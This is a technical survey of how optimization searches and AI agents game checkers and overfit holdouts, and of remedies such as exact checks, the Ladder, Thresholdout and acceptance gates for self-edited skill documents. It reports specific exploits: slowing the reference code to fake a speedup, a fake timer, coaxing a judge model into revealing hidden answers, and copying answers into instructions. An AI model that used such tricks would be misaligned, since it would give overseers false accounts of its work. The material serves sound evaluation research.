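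Replacing an approximate check with an exact one removes the gap that a search can exploit. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker looks at only 1,000 points, a search can find a function with a deep, narrow dip between two of them, which the checker misses. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict their failed integral problem to step functions, which are constant over intervals of fixed width and so have no room for such a dip. For another problem, they used two checkers, a fast one with ordinary rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions.

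When an exact check is impractical, a designer can use an approximate one that never overstates the score. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they used AlphaEvolve to search for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. Their program divides space into small cells and counts only those certain to stay inside the corridor throughout the journey, so the true volume is at least the volume counted. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran the calculation for the same path at several settings. With tight limits on movement between steps, the certified volume was 1.818 on a fine grid and 1.760 on a coarser one. Both are valid lower bounds, but the second is below the best earlier design's estimated volume of 1.770, so a coarse grid can hide real progress.

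Reviewers can also look for gaming by reading the strategy or the record of what an agent did. The US standards agency NIST used a tool that analyzes transcripts and found agents looking up newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. This is leakage by the earlier definitions, but reading exposes it too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) applies a review to Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, the review checks the fastest kernel and, if it games the test, rejects it and checks the next fastest. If the review misses a kernel that games the test, that kernel is likely to be chosen because it is likely to be among the fastest.

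Language models now do much of this reading, and a search can exploit them too. Georgiev and colleagues set up a guessing game in which a cheap model was given a hidden function and was supposed to answer only simple questions about it. AlphaEvolve's best programs became good at getting the model to reveal the function. Limiting the model's answers to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although many of the answers were wrong.

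Finally, one can compare the score with a plausible ceiling. For the integral problem, mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so any higher score had to be false. Similarly, a processor that reads 3 terabytes a second from memory needs at least a millisecond to read 3 gigabytes, so a kernel timed at a tenth of that can't have read all its input. But this check can miss smaller false gains, such as a false speedup of 1.3 times, because they stay below the ceiling.

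People who set a ceiling by expectation instead of proof can also reject discoveries. Claude's quantum circuits, some ten times better than the best published designs, would have looked suspicious. Georgiev and colleagues were themselves wrong about a limit, in a problem about which constants make an inequality hold for all polynomials of a given degree. For degree 5, they believed one constant had to be at least 0.6, but AlphaEvolve found no counterexample for values down to about 0.543. They then realized they had overlooked a condition, and another mathematician later proved the lower value.

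### Fixing the gaps one at a time

After Scaling Intelligence Lab patched known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. Patching may therefore be less reliable than ordinary debugging, even though a checker has a limited number of weak points and some can be fixed permanently, such as by moving the clock to a process that submissions can't touch so that the fake timer no longer works.

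Zhong and colleagues tested whether automatic patching can keep up with attacks. One AI agent attacked a checker and a second patched it. A patch counted only if an honest solution then passed the checker. The cycle repeated up to ten times for each task, and tasks shared their patches. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, did the attacking and patching in this cycle. Stronger models supplied the attacks for the final test, some with hints from published exploits.

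| Benchmark and attacker | Attacks that passed before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 50% | 39% |

The weak attacker could read the checking code, which on one task defined speedup as the standard code's time divided by the new kernel's time. So the attacker slowed down the standard code and recorded a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick. When the attacker couldn't read the code and tasks didn't share patches, the resulting KernelBench checker still let through 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints and 52% of those with hints.

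The zeros for KernelBench are less conclusive than they look. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same kernels against every version of the checker, so no attacker could adapt to the patches. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times, which excludes cheating that reported smaller speedups. The weak attacker was also still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped.

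The patches also made the checkers reject honest solutions. The agents' final KernelBench checker blocked every attack, but it also blocked every honest solution, because the one solution used to test the patches didn't use a common method of loading kernels. Zhong and colleagues had the patching model relax two defenses. Then 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions passed, and the attacks still failed. On an earlier version of the checker, the same relaxation had let 61% of the attacks made without hints through again. On Terminal Bench, where tasks have less in common, the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

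More searching still finds more gaps after patching. A single attack without hints succeeded 17% of the time, but with three attacks per task, at least one succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Both models used for the attacks are now much weaker than the best available, and a search that trains a model may make thousands of attempts per task.

Patching the checker cannot close every gap. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, an overwritten file looks the same as one the agent only deleted. Telling them apart would require access to the underlying disk.

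## Holdouts and what repeated use does to them

A search that tries strategies on a fixed set of tasks can produce one that works on those tasks and few others, even if the checker has no gaps. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept the versions that did best on its practice tasks. It finished with a perfect score on those tasks and 66.7% on a separate test. When it chose versions by their scores on tasks outside the practice set, it got 67.3% on the test. The extra tasks hardly improved the strategy, but without them its owner would have expected it to score 100% on the test.

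### A holdout used once

Suppose a team sets 500 tasks aside, finishes the search, and only then tests the winning strategy on them. The search had no information about these tasks, so it could not have fitted the strategy to them. The strategy's score on them is therefore right on average, no matter how many strategies the search tried.

The remaining error comes from chance in which tasks the team happened to draw. If a strategy succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

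p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 400 successes in 500 tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 3.5 percentage points. The table uses an exact method (Clopper–Pearson), which also works for small samples.

| Tasks in the holdout | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 79% to 81% |

Fifty tasks are too few to distinguish a strategy that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in three. Many teams that work on AI agents have even fewer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes holdouts of four to eight cases, where one case is worth 12 to 25 points, and acknowledges that these show only gross failures. It defends a result from its largest suite, where scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. But a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is a gain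 of two cases, which could happen by chance if the agent behaves a little differently on each run.

Testing several finished strategies on one holdout does limited harm. If a team fixes k strategies before looking at any holdout score, then with 95% confidence every score is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its true value, where n is the number of holdout tasks. With 5,000 tasks, this margin is 1.9 points for one strategy and 3.3 points for a thousand. The formula is conservative, so the 1.9-point margin is wider than the interval in the table. The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence which strategies the team tests next.

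### How feedback creates false skill

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public rankings of machine learning contests that shows how much damage feedback can do. Imagine a holdout of 4,000 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them right. An optimizer that knows nothing about the task proceeds as follows:

1. It submits 400 strategies, each of which picks an action at random in every situation.
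2. It receives each strategy's score on the holdout.
3. It keeps the strategies that scored above 50%, which is about 200 of them.
4. It builds a final strategy that takes whichever action most of the kept strategies chose.

Random strategies scored on a holdout of 4,000 situations have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4,000, or 0.79 percentage points, and those that score above 50% average 50.63%. Suppose the final strategy follows the majority vote of 200 of these above-average strategies. In each holdout situation, the right action gets about 2.5 more votes than the wrong one on average, and that lead has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 votes. The final strategy therefore picks the right action about 57% of the time on the holdout, but only 50% of the time in new situations.

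With k submissions and n situations, the vote scores about Φ(0.56·√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with the score of the best single random strategy, which is inflated only because that strategy was picked for scoring highest.

| Random strategies submitted | Average score of the best one | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 54% |
| 400 | 52.4% | 57% |
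| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% |

The optimizer is never given a correct answer, but each score contains a little information about the answers, and the vote adds it up. A search that combines parts of its best candidates can also accumulate this information by accident.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the strongest 500. The combination scored over 63% on the holdout, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50%.

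### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training tasks freely but can learn about the holdout only through the algorithm's answers. Its settings are a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Lap(b) denotes a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with an average absolute value of b.

1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ) and set a working threshold T̂ = T + γ.
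2. When the analyst submits a strategy, check the budget. If B is below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, draw η from Lap(4σ) and compute the strategy's average score on the training tasks and on the holdout.
4. If the two averages differ by more than T̂ + η, return the holdout average plus a random number from Lap(σ). Then subtract 1 from B and draw a new γ to reset T̂.
5. If they don't, return the training average.

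Suppose the threshold is 4 points and no noise is added. If a strategy scores 82% in training and 80% on the holdout, the analyst receives the training score, 82%, and learns only that the two scores are close. If a strategy scores 90% in training and 78% on the holdout, the analyst receives the holdout score, 78%, and the budget falls by one.

Thresholdout defeats the voting attack. Random strategies score close to 50% on both sets, so Thresholdout returns their training scores, which contain no information about the holdout's answers. The vote therefore fits the training tasks rather than the holdout. When the optimizer submits the vote, its training score is well above its holdout score, so Thresholdout returns the holdout score.

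The budget limits only the answers in step 4. The number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose overfitting. The noise prevents those few answers from revealing much about any one holdout task.

The proven guarantee, however, requires a very large holdout. If a team wants 1,000 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 69 million holdout tasks. In their own experiments, they used 10,000 examples and less cautious settings than the proof needs. Thresholdout still gave valid estimates on the random data, and in a second experiment it let the analyst find a real pattern. A team with 500 tasks could use it with similarly relaxed settings, but without the guarantee.

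### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler and gives less information. It stores the best published score so far and uses a step size of, say, one percentage point. If a new strategy beats the stored score by more than one step, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest step, publishes it and stores it as the new best. Otherwise it publishes the old best again. If the stored score is 70%, the Ladder publishes 70% for a strategy that scores 70.6% and 71% for one that scores 71.4%.

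Scores can't exceed 100%, so at most about 100 one-point improvements are possible, however many strategies the optimizer submits. This limits how many different sequences of replies the optimizer can receive, and so how many different strategies those replies could lead to. The margin for strategies fixed in advance then applies to all of them at once. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submitted strategies and a holdout of size n, the error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(kn)/n, while under the voting attack an ordinary ranking's error grows with √(k/n).

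A second version of the Ladder doesn't need a chosen step size, because it requires each improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference between the new strategy and the record holder. With 4,000 labels, this version had only a small error under a voting attack adapted to it. It also barely changed the rankings when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real contest submissions. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, not that it was needed there.

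One participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the holdout has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Fifty copies of an AI agent that have separate records but share what they learn would create the same problem.

### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Large studies in 2019 found that ordinary reuse had done far less damage than such attacks could. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests on Kaggle, which ranks entrants on a public part of the test set during a contest and on a private part at the end. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions for a public set of 3,171 examples. On a two-choice problem of that size, a single attacker with as many submissions could have reached about 94% by voting.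 Yet the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by only about one point, and the private scores tended to be higher.

The contests with large gaps usually had tiny test sets or test sets whose parts differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on new images collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop could come from adaptation to the old images, a systematic difference between the old and new images, or chance, which accounts for about one point with 10,000 images. The main cause was probably that the new images were harder. Adaptation should have hurt the newest models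 most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune them to the old images, but those models lost the least accuracy, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Blum and Hardt suggested that reusing a holdout might be harmless when researchers check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, because they are then following the Ladder algorithm without knowing it.

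### What agents have changed

An agent can submit more candidates than a person and has no habits to restrain it. Even so, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting when Claude agents developed machine learning models on eight datasets, in runs of up to several hundred attempts. The agents saw only a score on a validation set (data for comparing candidates during a search). The models' scores on a hidden holdout rose along with their validation scores.

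Results were at least as good when the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. This one-bit form of the Ladder also provides confidence intervals. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the basic formula gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. As a test for overfitting, a fresh agent tried to reproduce each result from the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens (word fragments). A description that short can usually convey a genuine method but not memorized answers. The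 fresh agent failed for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only 6 of the other 64.

Other recent work on tuning also finds mild effects. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and found that choosing settings on the test set raised scores significantly on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than other sources of noise. The ranking hardly changed if every model was tuned the same way. Each search tried only 30 random settings, so this is weak evidence about a long search that learns from its results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from overfitting to the validation set in about 60% of searches, but some harm in the rest.

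Apparent overfitting may also be noise. Earlier work on AI research agents found that choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates in old Kaggle contests by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap overstates overfitting, because an entry chosen by its test score benefits from luck on the test. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used 80% of the labeled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% only for the final choice, and hid the answers to the last two sets from the agents. Performance then kept rising between 24 and 72 hours of searching, and they attribute the earlier declines to inconsistent scoring.

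Results are worse for searches that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. For three models, the gains on the test tasks were 1.2, 0 and −1.4 points. A score on 34 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement, but these results show no sign of one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports an optimizer that improved on its first set of tasks but helped little or made results worse on the next.

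Much of this contrast probably comes from how much information the search receives. Bertran and colleagues' agents received single scores based on thousands of examples. A harness search uses full records of attempts at a few dozen tasks, so it can easily produce instructions that help only with those tasks.

### Choosing what to hold out

A random split works for independent photographs, but the situations that strategies face are often related. Market data needs a split by time, with the holdout last and usually a gap between it and the training data. Suppose a search trains a rule to predict returns over the next 20 trading days, using examples dated up to December 31. The last examples include January prices, so a holdout that starts on January 1 overlaps with them. Leaving out 20 trading days between the two parts, a gap traders call an embargo, removes the overlap.

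A holdout split by date tests only one stretch of history, and researchers may already know what happened in it. Bailey and colleagues consider holdouts unreliable for backtests, so they proposed estimating the probability of backtest overfitting.

Office and programming tasks often come in families, such as 50 refund requests that differ only in names and amounts. If a random split puts some of each family on both sides, the holdout measures how well the strategy handles familiar requests, so each family should go entirely on one side. Families also make a holdout less informative than its size suggests. With m tasks per family and a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, n tasks give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 500 tasks in ten families and a correlation of 0.2, the confidence interval is about as wide as for 46 independent tasks.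 Roelofs and colleagues found a large gap in a contest whose roughly 4,000 test examples came from just seven people.

Holding out whole environments is a harder test than holding out tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses a mix of tasks from five benchmarks in the search, then tests on held-out tasks and on five other benchmarks. A strategy that improves results on new tasks but not in new environments may be fitted to the conventions of one program. The new environment may also be harder, so the team should run the original strategy there too and compare the results.

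### Who can see the tasks and scores

A coding agent with internet access may be able to find or reconstruct a holdout. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) avoids this by assembling its holdout of economic data from 2017 to 2025 only after the agent's search ended. It also recommends cutting off internet access and restricting file permissions during the search.

Holdout scores need protection as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that extracts only the overall pass rate from the holdout after each round. This is much safer than showing the agent its mistakes, but a person who stops the search when the rate peaks has still used the holdout to choose a strategy. *SoL-Pi* (2026) is stricter. It freezes the candidate before testing it on a separate benchmark. If the candidate fails, the procedure rejects it without starting another round of improvement.

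After the test, the team should publish every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best one. In a simulation, testing ten versions this way raised the best score by about 100 points.

A team that has acted on a holdout result should treat that holdout as part of the search and draw a new one, though traders have to wait for new prices before they can do so.

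### Errors that the search and holdout share

An error in the physics or the simulated people affects a holdout from the same simulator as much as it affects the search, just as the fake timer did in KernelBench. Suppose a support agent offers every angry customer a refund, and the simulated customers never abuse this. The agent might succeed on 80% of 5,000 held-out simulated conversations, with a margin of one point. If real customers learn to act angry, its real success rate could be far lower, and another 50,000 simulated conversations would only narrow the interval around 80%. Finding the error requires testing the agent on real customers or on customers from a separately built simulator.

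## Acceptance gates for agents that revise their own skills

A holdout works best when a team uses it once, on a finished strategy. Some AI agents never have a finished strategy, because they keep rewriting their own instructions as they gain experience. A person or a program has to decide whether to keep each rewrite, which can mean hundreds of decisions in a long run.

### How an agent edits its skill document

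A skill document is a text that an agent reads before each task. It contains procedures, rules of thumb and warnings about common mistakes. The underlying AI model stays the same, so whatever the agent learns from practice has to go into this text. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe a typical loop:

1. The agent attempts a batch of practice tasks with the current document, and a checker scores each attempt.
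2. A second model reads the records of these attempts, with failures and successes in separate groups, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The program applies only a few of the most promising edits, so that a single step can't rewrite the whole document.
4. The agent attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited document. If the score is higher than before, the edited document replaces the current one. Otherwise the program discards the edits and later shows them to the second model as examples of what didn't work.

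Step 4 is the acceptance gate. With this simple rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored an average of 23.5 percentage points higher on the test tasks of six benchmarks than it did without a skill document. On spreadsheet tasks, its score rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. The final documents were short and contained one to four accepted edits. The rule can let large improvements through, but it also accepts many edits that don't help.

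### Why a higher average is weak evidence

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next without any change to its instructions. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) describes a system that uses 20 validation problems. Running the same team of agents again changed the outcome on about a third of them. With this much noise, an edit that has no effect still has a 42% chance of scoring higher than the old version.

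A larger validation set doesn't reduce this chance. With 200 problems it is 48%, because exact ties become rarer and the rule accepts any rise. More problems make it easier, though, to reject an edit that causes real harm. Storing the best score also helps a little, since an edit accepted by luck raises the score that later edits have to beat.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this rule accepts worthless edits. Small language models solved school mathematics and science problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no gain, and the weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse. These models had at most 3 billion parameters. A stronger model may give steadier answers, which would make worthless edits less likely to pass by chance.

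The average also hides damage. An edit that fixes 11 tasks and breaks 10 raises the score by one task, so the rule accepts it. Such edits are common. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports that, of 383 edits a system rejected after replaying tasks, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made other behavior worse. The system replayed at most two cases of other behavior in each round, so it probably missed some of the damage.

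### SAGE: counting wins and regressions

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep SkillOpt's way of proposing edits and change only the gate. SAGE runs the current document and the edited one on the same validation tasks. A win is a task that only the edited document solves, and a regression is a task that only the current document solves. All other tasks are ties. With w wins and ℓ regressions, SAGE accepts an edit if it meets three conditions:

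- The discounted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero. The penalty λ is at least 1. If λ is 2, each regression cancels two wins.
- An exact binomial test gives a p-value below a chosen level α.
- The regressions make up no more than a share τ of the tasks that the current document solves.

The binomial test ignores ties, because they don't show which document is better. Among the m = w + ℓ remaining tasks, wins exactly pay for regressions when their share is q = λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/2 for λ = 1 and 2/3 for λ = 2. The p-value is the chance of getting at least w wins if the true share is only q:

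p = Pr[Bin(m, q) ≥ w]

For λ = 1, p can be calculated by treating each win or regression as a fair coin toss, with heads for a win. Eight wins and no regressions correspond to eight heads in a row, one of 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences, so p = 1/256 ≈ 0.004. For five wins and three regressions, 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 sequences have at least five heads, so p = 93/256 ≈ 0.36. The usual rule would accept both edits, but at a level of 0.05, SAGE accepts only the edit with eight wins.

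| Wins | Regressions | p-value for λ = 1 | p-value for λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The cap matters when an edit has many wins. Suppose the current document solves 60 of 100 tasks, and an edit fixes 20 others but breaks 6. For λ = 1 the p-value is 0.005, which is convincing evidence of a net gain. But the edit breaks 10% of the tasks that were solved before, so a cap of 5% would reject it. If λ, α and τ are all 1, SAGE accepts exactly the edits that the usual rule accepts.

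Wang, Xia and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models, giving both gates the same number of proposed edits. They define the regression rate as the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE had the lower rate in 19 of the 20 settings and the same rate in the other one. It also had the higher final score in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. These are the results for the model DeepSeek-V4:

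| Benchmark | Regression rate, usual gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, usual gate | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 36.5% | 0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 42.8% | 0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

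The regression rate falls partly by design, because SAGE rejects edits that cause regressions. Some of the regressions under the usual gate may also be noise, since an agent will fail some tasks it solved before even when its document hasn't changed. The final scores are better evidence because the gate doesn't use them, and SAGE's higher scores in all 20 settings are hard to explain by chance.

Counting wins and regressions without the significance test raised scores by an average of 6.2 points, and adding the test raised them by another 2.5. With λ = 1 and no cap, counting would lead to the same accepted edits as using the average, so the 6.2 points must come from the penalty or the cap.

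Wang, Xia and colleagues don't report how many edits each gate accepted, the values of λ, α and τ, or the scores of the starting documents. It is therefore unclear whether SAGE picked out the good edits or accepted very few, since a gate that accepts nothing has a regression rate of zero.

### What the gates missed on unseen episodes

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, studied this question by checking the gate's decisions afterwards. In their benchmark, EvoPathBench, an agent trades through five episodes in a simulated market based on real cryptocurrency data and can revise its skill document after each episode. At every revision, Lin and colleagues tested the current document and all the proposed ones on episodes that the gate had never used.

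They compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one, which required an improvement on the validation cases and limited the regressions.

| Measure | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved results on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible gain that the rule captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |
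| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but the validation results agreed with later results no more often than before. They agreed 56% of the time, which is not much better than guessing whether an edit will help or hurt. In a related comparison, the share of revisions that ended in a saved edit fell by 61 percentage points with the safeguards. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards made the agents more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by recognizing the better ones.

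With the safeguards, the share of useful edits among the accepted ones tripled, whereas rejecting edits at random would have left it unchanged. Still, about 70% of the edits that passed the safeguards brought no improvement on unseen episodes.

Although the safeguarded agents accepted fewer edits, they traded better than agents without safeguards on new episodes of both familiar and changed kinds, and they lost less of their earlier ability. A harmful edit affects every later task until someone removes it, whereas a missed improvement leaves the agent unchanged, and the agent may find it again.

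The balance between improving on new tasks and preserving performance on earlier ones changes when old rules stop being true. In one EvoPathBench run, the market's behavior had reversed after the first few episodes. The gate rejected a proposed document for causing too many regressions, although it raised the score on the new task by 12.1 points and lowered the average on earlier tasks by only 2.9. The document with the highest overall average did 8.9 points worse on the new task. SAGE's penalty could cause the same mistake, because it counts every broken task as a loss, even one that rewards an outdated rule.

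### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies found that stricter gates produced better agents, but their results suggest different explanations. If SAGE works by separating reliable edits from lucky ones, its validation results must predict later performance, but validation results in EvoPathBench barely did.

Differences between the experiments may explain much of this. Most of SAGE's benchmarks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, while a trading score depends heavily on chance. The safeguards in EvoPathBench had no significance test, so Lin and colleagues did not test SAGE itself. Their agents also had only a few past episodes to build validation cases from. With five cases, SAGE at λ = 1 and a significance level of 0.05 could accept an edit only if the edit won all five.

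An experiment with a different kind of gate suggests that accepting fewer edits is not enough. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their skill document after every task, where full validation each time would be too slow. The researchers scored a large collection of documents in advance and trained a small model to pick the better of two from their text. Of 1,137 rewrites by their basic writing model, 50% were better than the document they replaced and 42% were worse.

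On ALFWorld, the trained selector accepted about 43% of rewrites, and the agents succeeded on 56.5% of tasks. Agents that accepted every rewrite succeeded on 45.5%. When the document was picked at random from those written so far, only 13% of rewrites were adopted and the success rate was about 44%, so the improvement in this experiment came from which rewrites the selector accepted, not from accepting fewer of them.

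When the selector compared a rewrite with the document it came from, it picked the better one 86% of the time. This is far above the 56% agreement in EvoPathBench, but the selector was trained on the same families of household tasks that the agents later used it for. It must be retrained for each benchmark. It also can't help when every available document is bad. On one family of tasks, the largest model did better with no skill document than with the selected one.

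Even a precise validation result can be misleading if the tasks change. Lin and colleagues tested an agent with one saved document 50 times on each of two episodes. It beat an agent without the document in 43 runs on the familiar kind of episode, but did worse in 48 runs on the changed kind.

*SkillEvoReg* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence while SkillOpt was editing a document for spreadsheet tasks. Between the fourth and eighth rounds of practice, the validation score rose from 54% to 59%, while the score on workbooks with a different structure fell from 47% to 38%. Of the 40 tasks on those workbooks, 13 got worse and 5 got better. A binomial test gives p = 0.05 for this split, which overstates the evidence because Nie and colleagues chose the fourth round after seeing that it was the peak.

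### Stopping bad skills before others build on them

Some agents keep a pool of many skills instead of one document. A new skill may be useful alone but conflict with others in the pool, which the agent reads while writing more skills. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies such an agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

Without a gate, the agent's success rate rose from 48% after the first round to 62% after the third, then fell to 50% after the fifth, by which time the agent had accumulated 179 skills. When skills had to pass a gate before entering the pool, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills.

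The gate has four checks. A program checks the format of each new skill. The agent then replays 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and the skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Finally, the gate builds a set from the surviving skills one at a time, adding a skill only if it improves the results of the whole set. Shang and colleagues removed each check in turn:

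| Gate | Success rate after five rounds | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay of held-out tasks | 62% | 45 |

The checks that run the agent mattered most. Reading a skill can reveal a contradiction but not whether the advice works, and testing skills separately can't reveal that two of them conflict. However, each success rate comes from only 50 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is one task. The agent also learned its skills from the same tasks.

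The evidence is weaker on separate tasks. The agent solved 11 of 25 test tasks (44%) with the gated skills and 8 (32%) with three basic skills written by people. On another benchmark with 200 simpler tasks, it scored 69.0% with the gated skills and 65.5% with the ungated ones.

The replay check is lenient because a skill that changes nothing passes whenever it ties or does better by chance, which happens more than half the time by the same reasoning as for the average rule. Shang and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a skill that seems neutral alone may be useful in combination with others, and they rely on the joint selection to remove those that turn out not to be.

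The ungated pool's success rate had fallen 12.3 points from its peak, and removing eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 points. The agent had read those skills while writing later ones, so the later skills contained the same errors. For example, a faulty skill about resolving conflicts in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, led to two more skills about merging code. After the original was removed, the agent still used the other two and failed four of seven Git tasks.

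Removing the harmful skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points, but the remaining 5.6 were still lost. Most systems couldn't identify those descendants because they don't record which skills the agent had read when it wrote a new one. These differences are small for a test of 50 tasks, but the Git example shows how the errors spread.

Removing individual skills cannot undo the damage, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible, but restoring a saved version of the whole pool can. A team that had saved the pool after the third round could have returned to 62%, though it would have lost the 74 skills added since. Saved versions make a wrong acceptance much less damaging, but they don't replace a gate, because the team still has to notice the decline.

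### Checks on the text of an edit

An edit can raise the validation score by including answers. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate model to check whether failed practice questions and their answers have been copied into the agent's instructions. The gate also rejects edits that add more than five worked examples. An edit that passes these checks must then do at least as well as the current version on the latest batch of 40 tasks, and lose no more than one task on either of the previous two batches.

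On questions about telephone network equipment, accuracy was 86.9% with the text checks and 80.1% without them. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the system without the performance checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped. Checking for copied answers also can't catch an edit that fits the practice tasks less obviously, such as a rule that happens to suit the layout of the practice spreadsheets.

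Nie and colleagues try to prevent such rules from building up. They hide parts of the skill document while the second model writes edits, so that new edits depend less on the exact wording of old ones. When an edit adds too much complexity, another step merges, rewrites or deletes some of the new text. They also test each edit on a task altered to expose its likely weakness.

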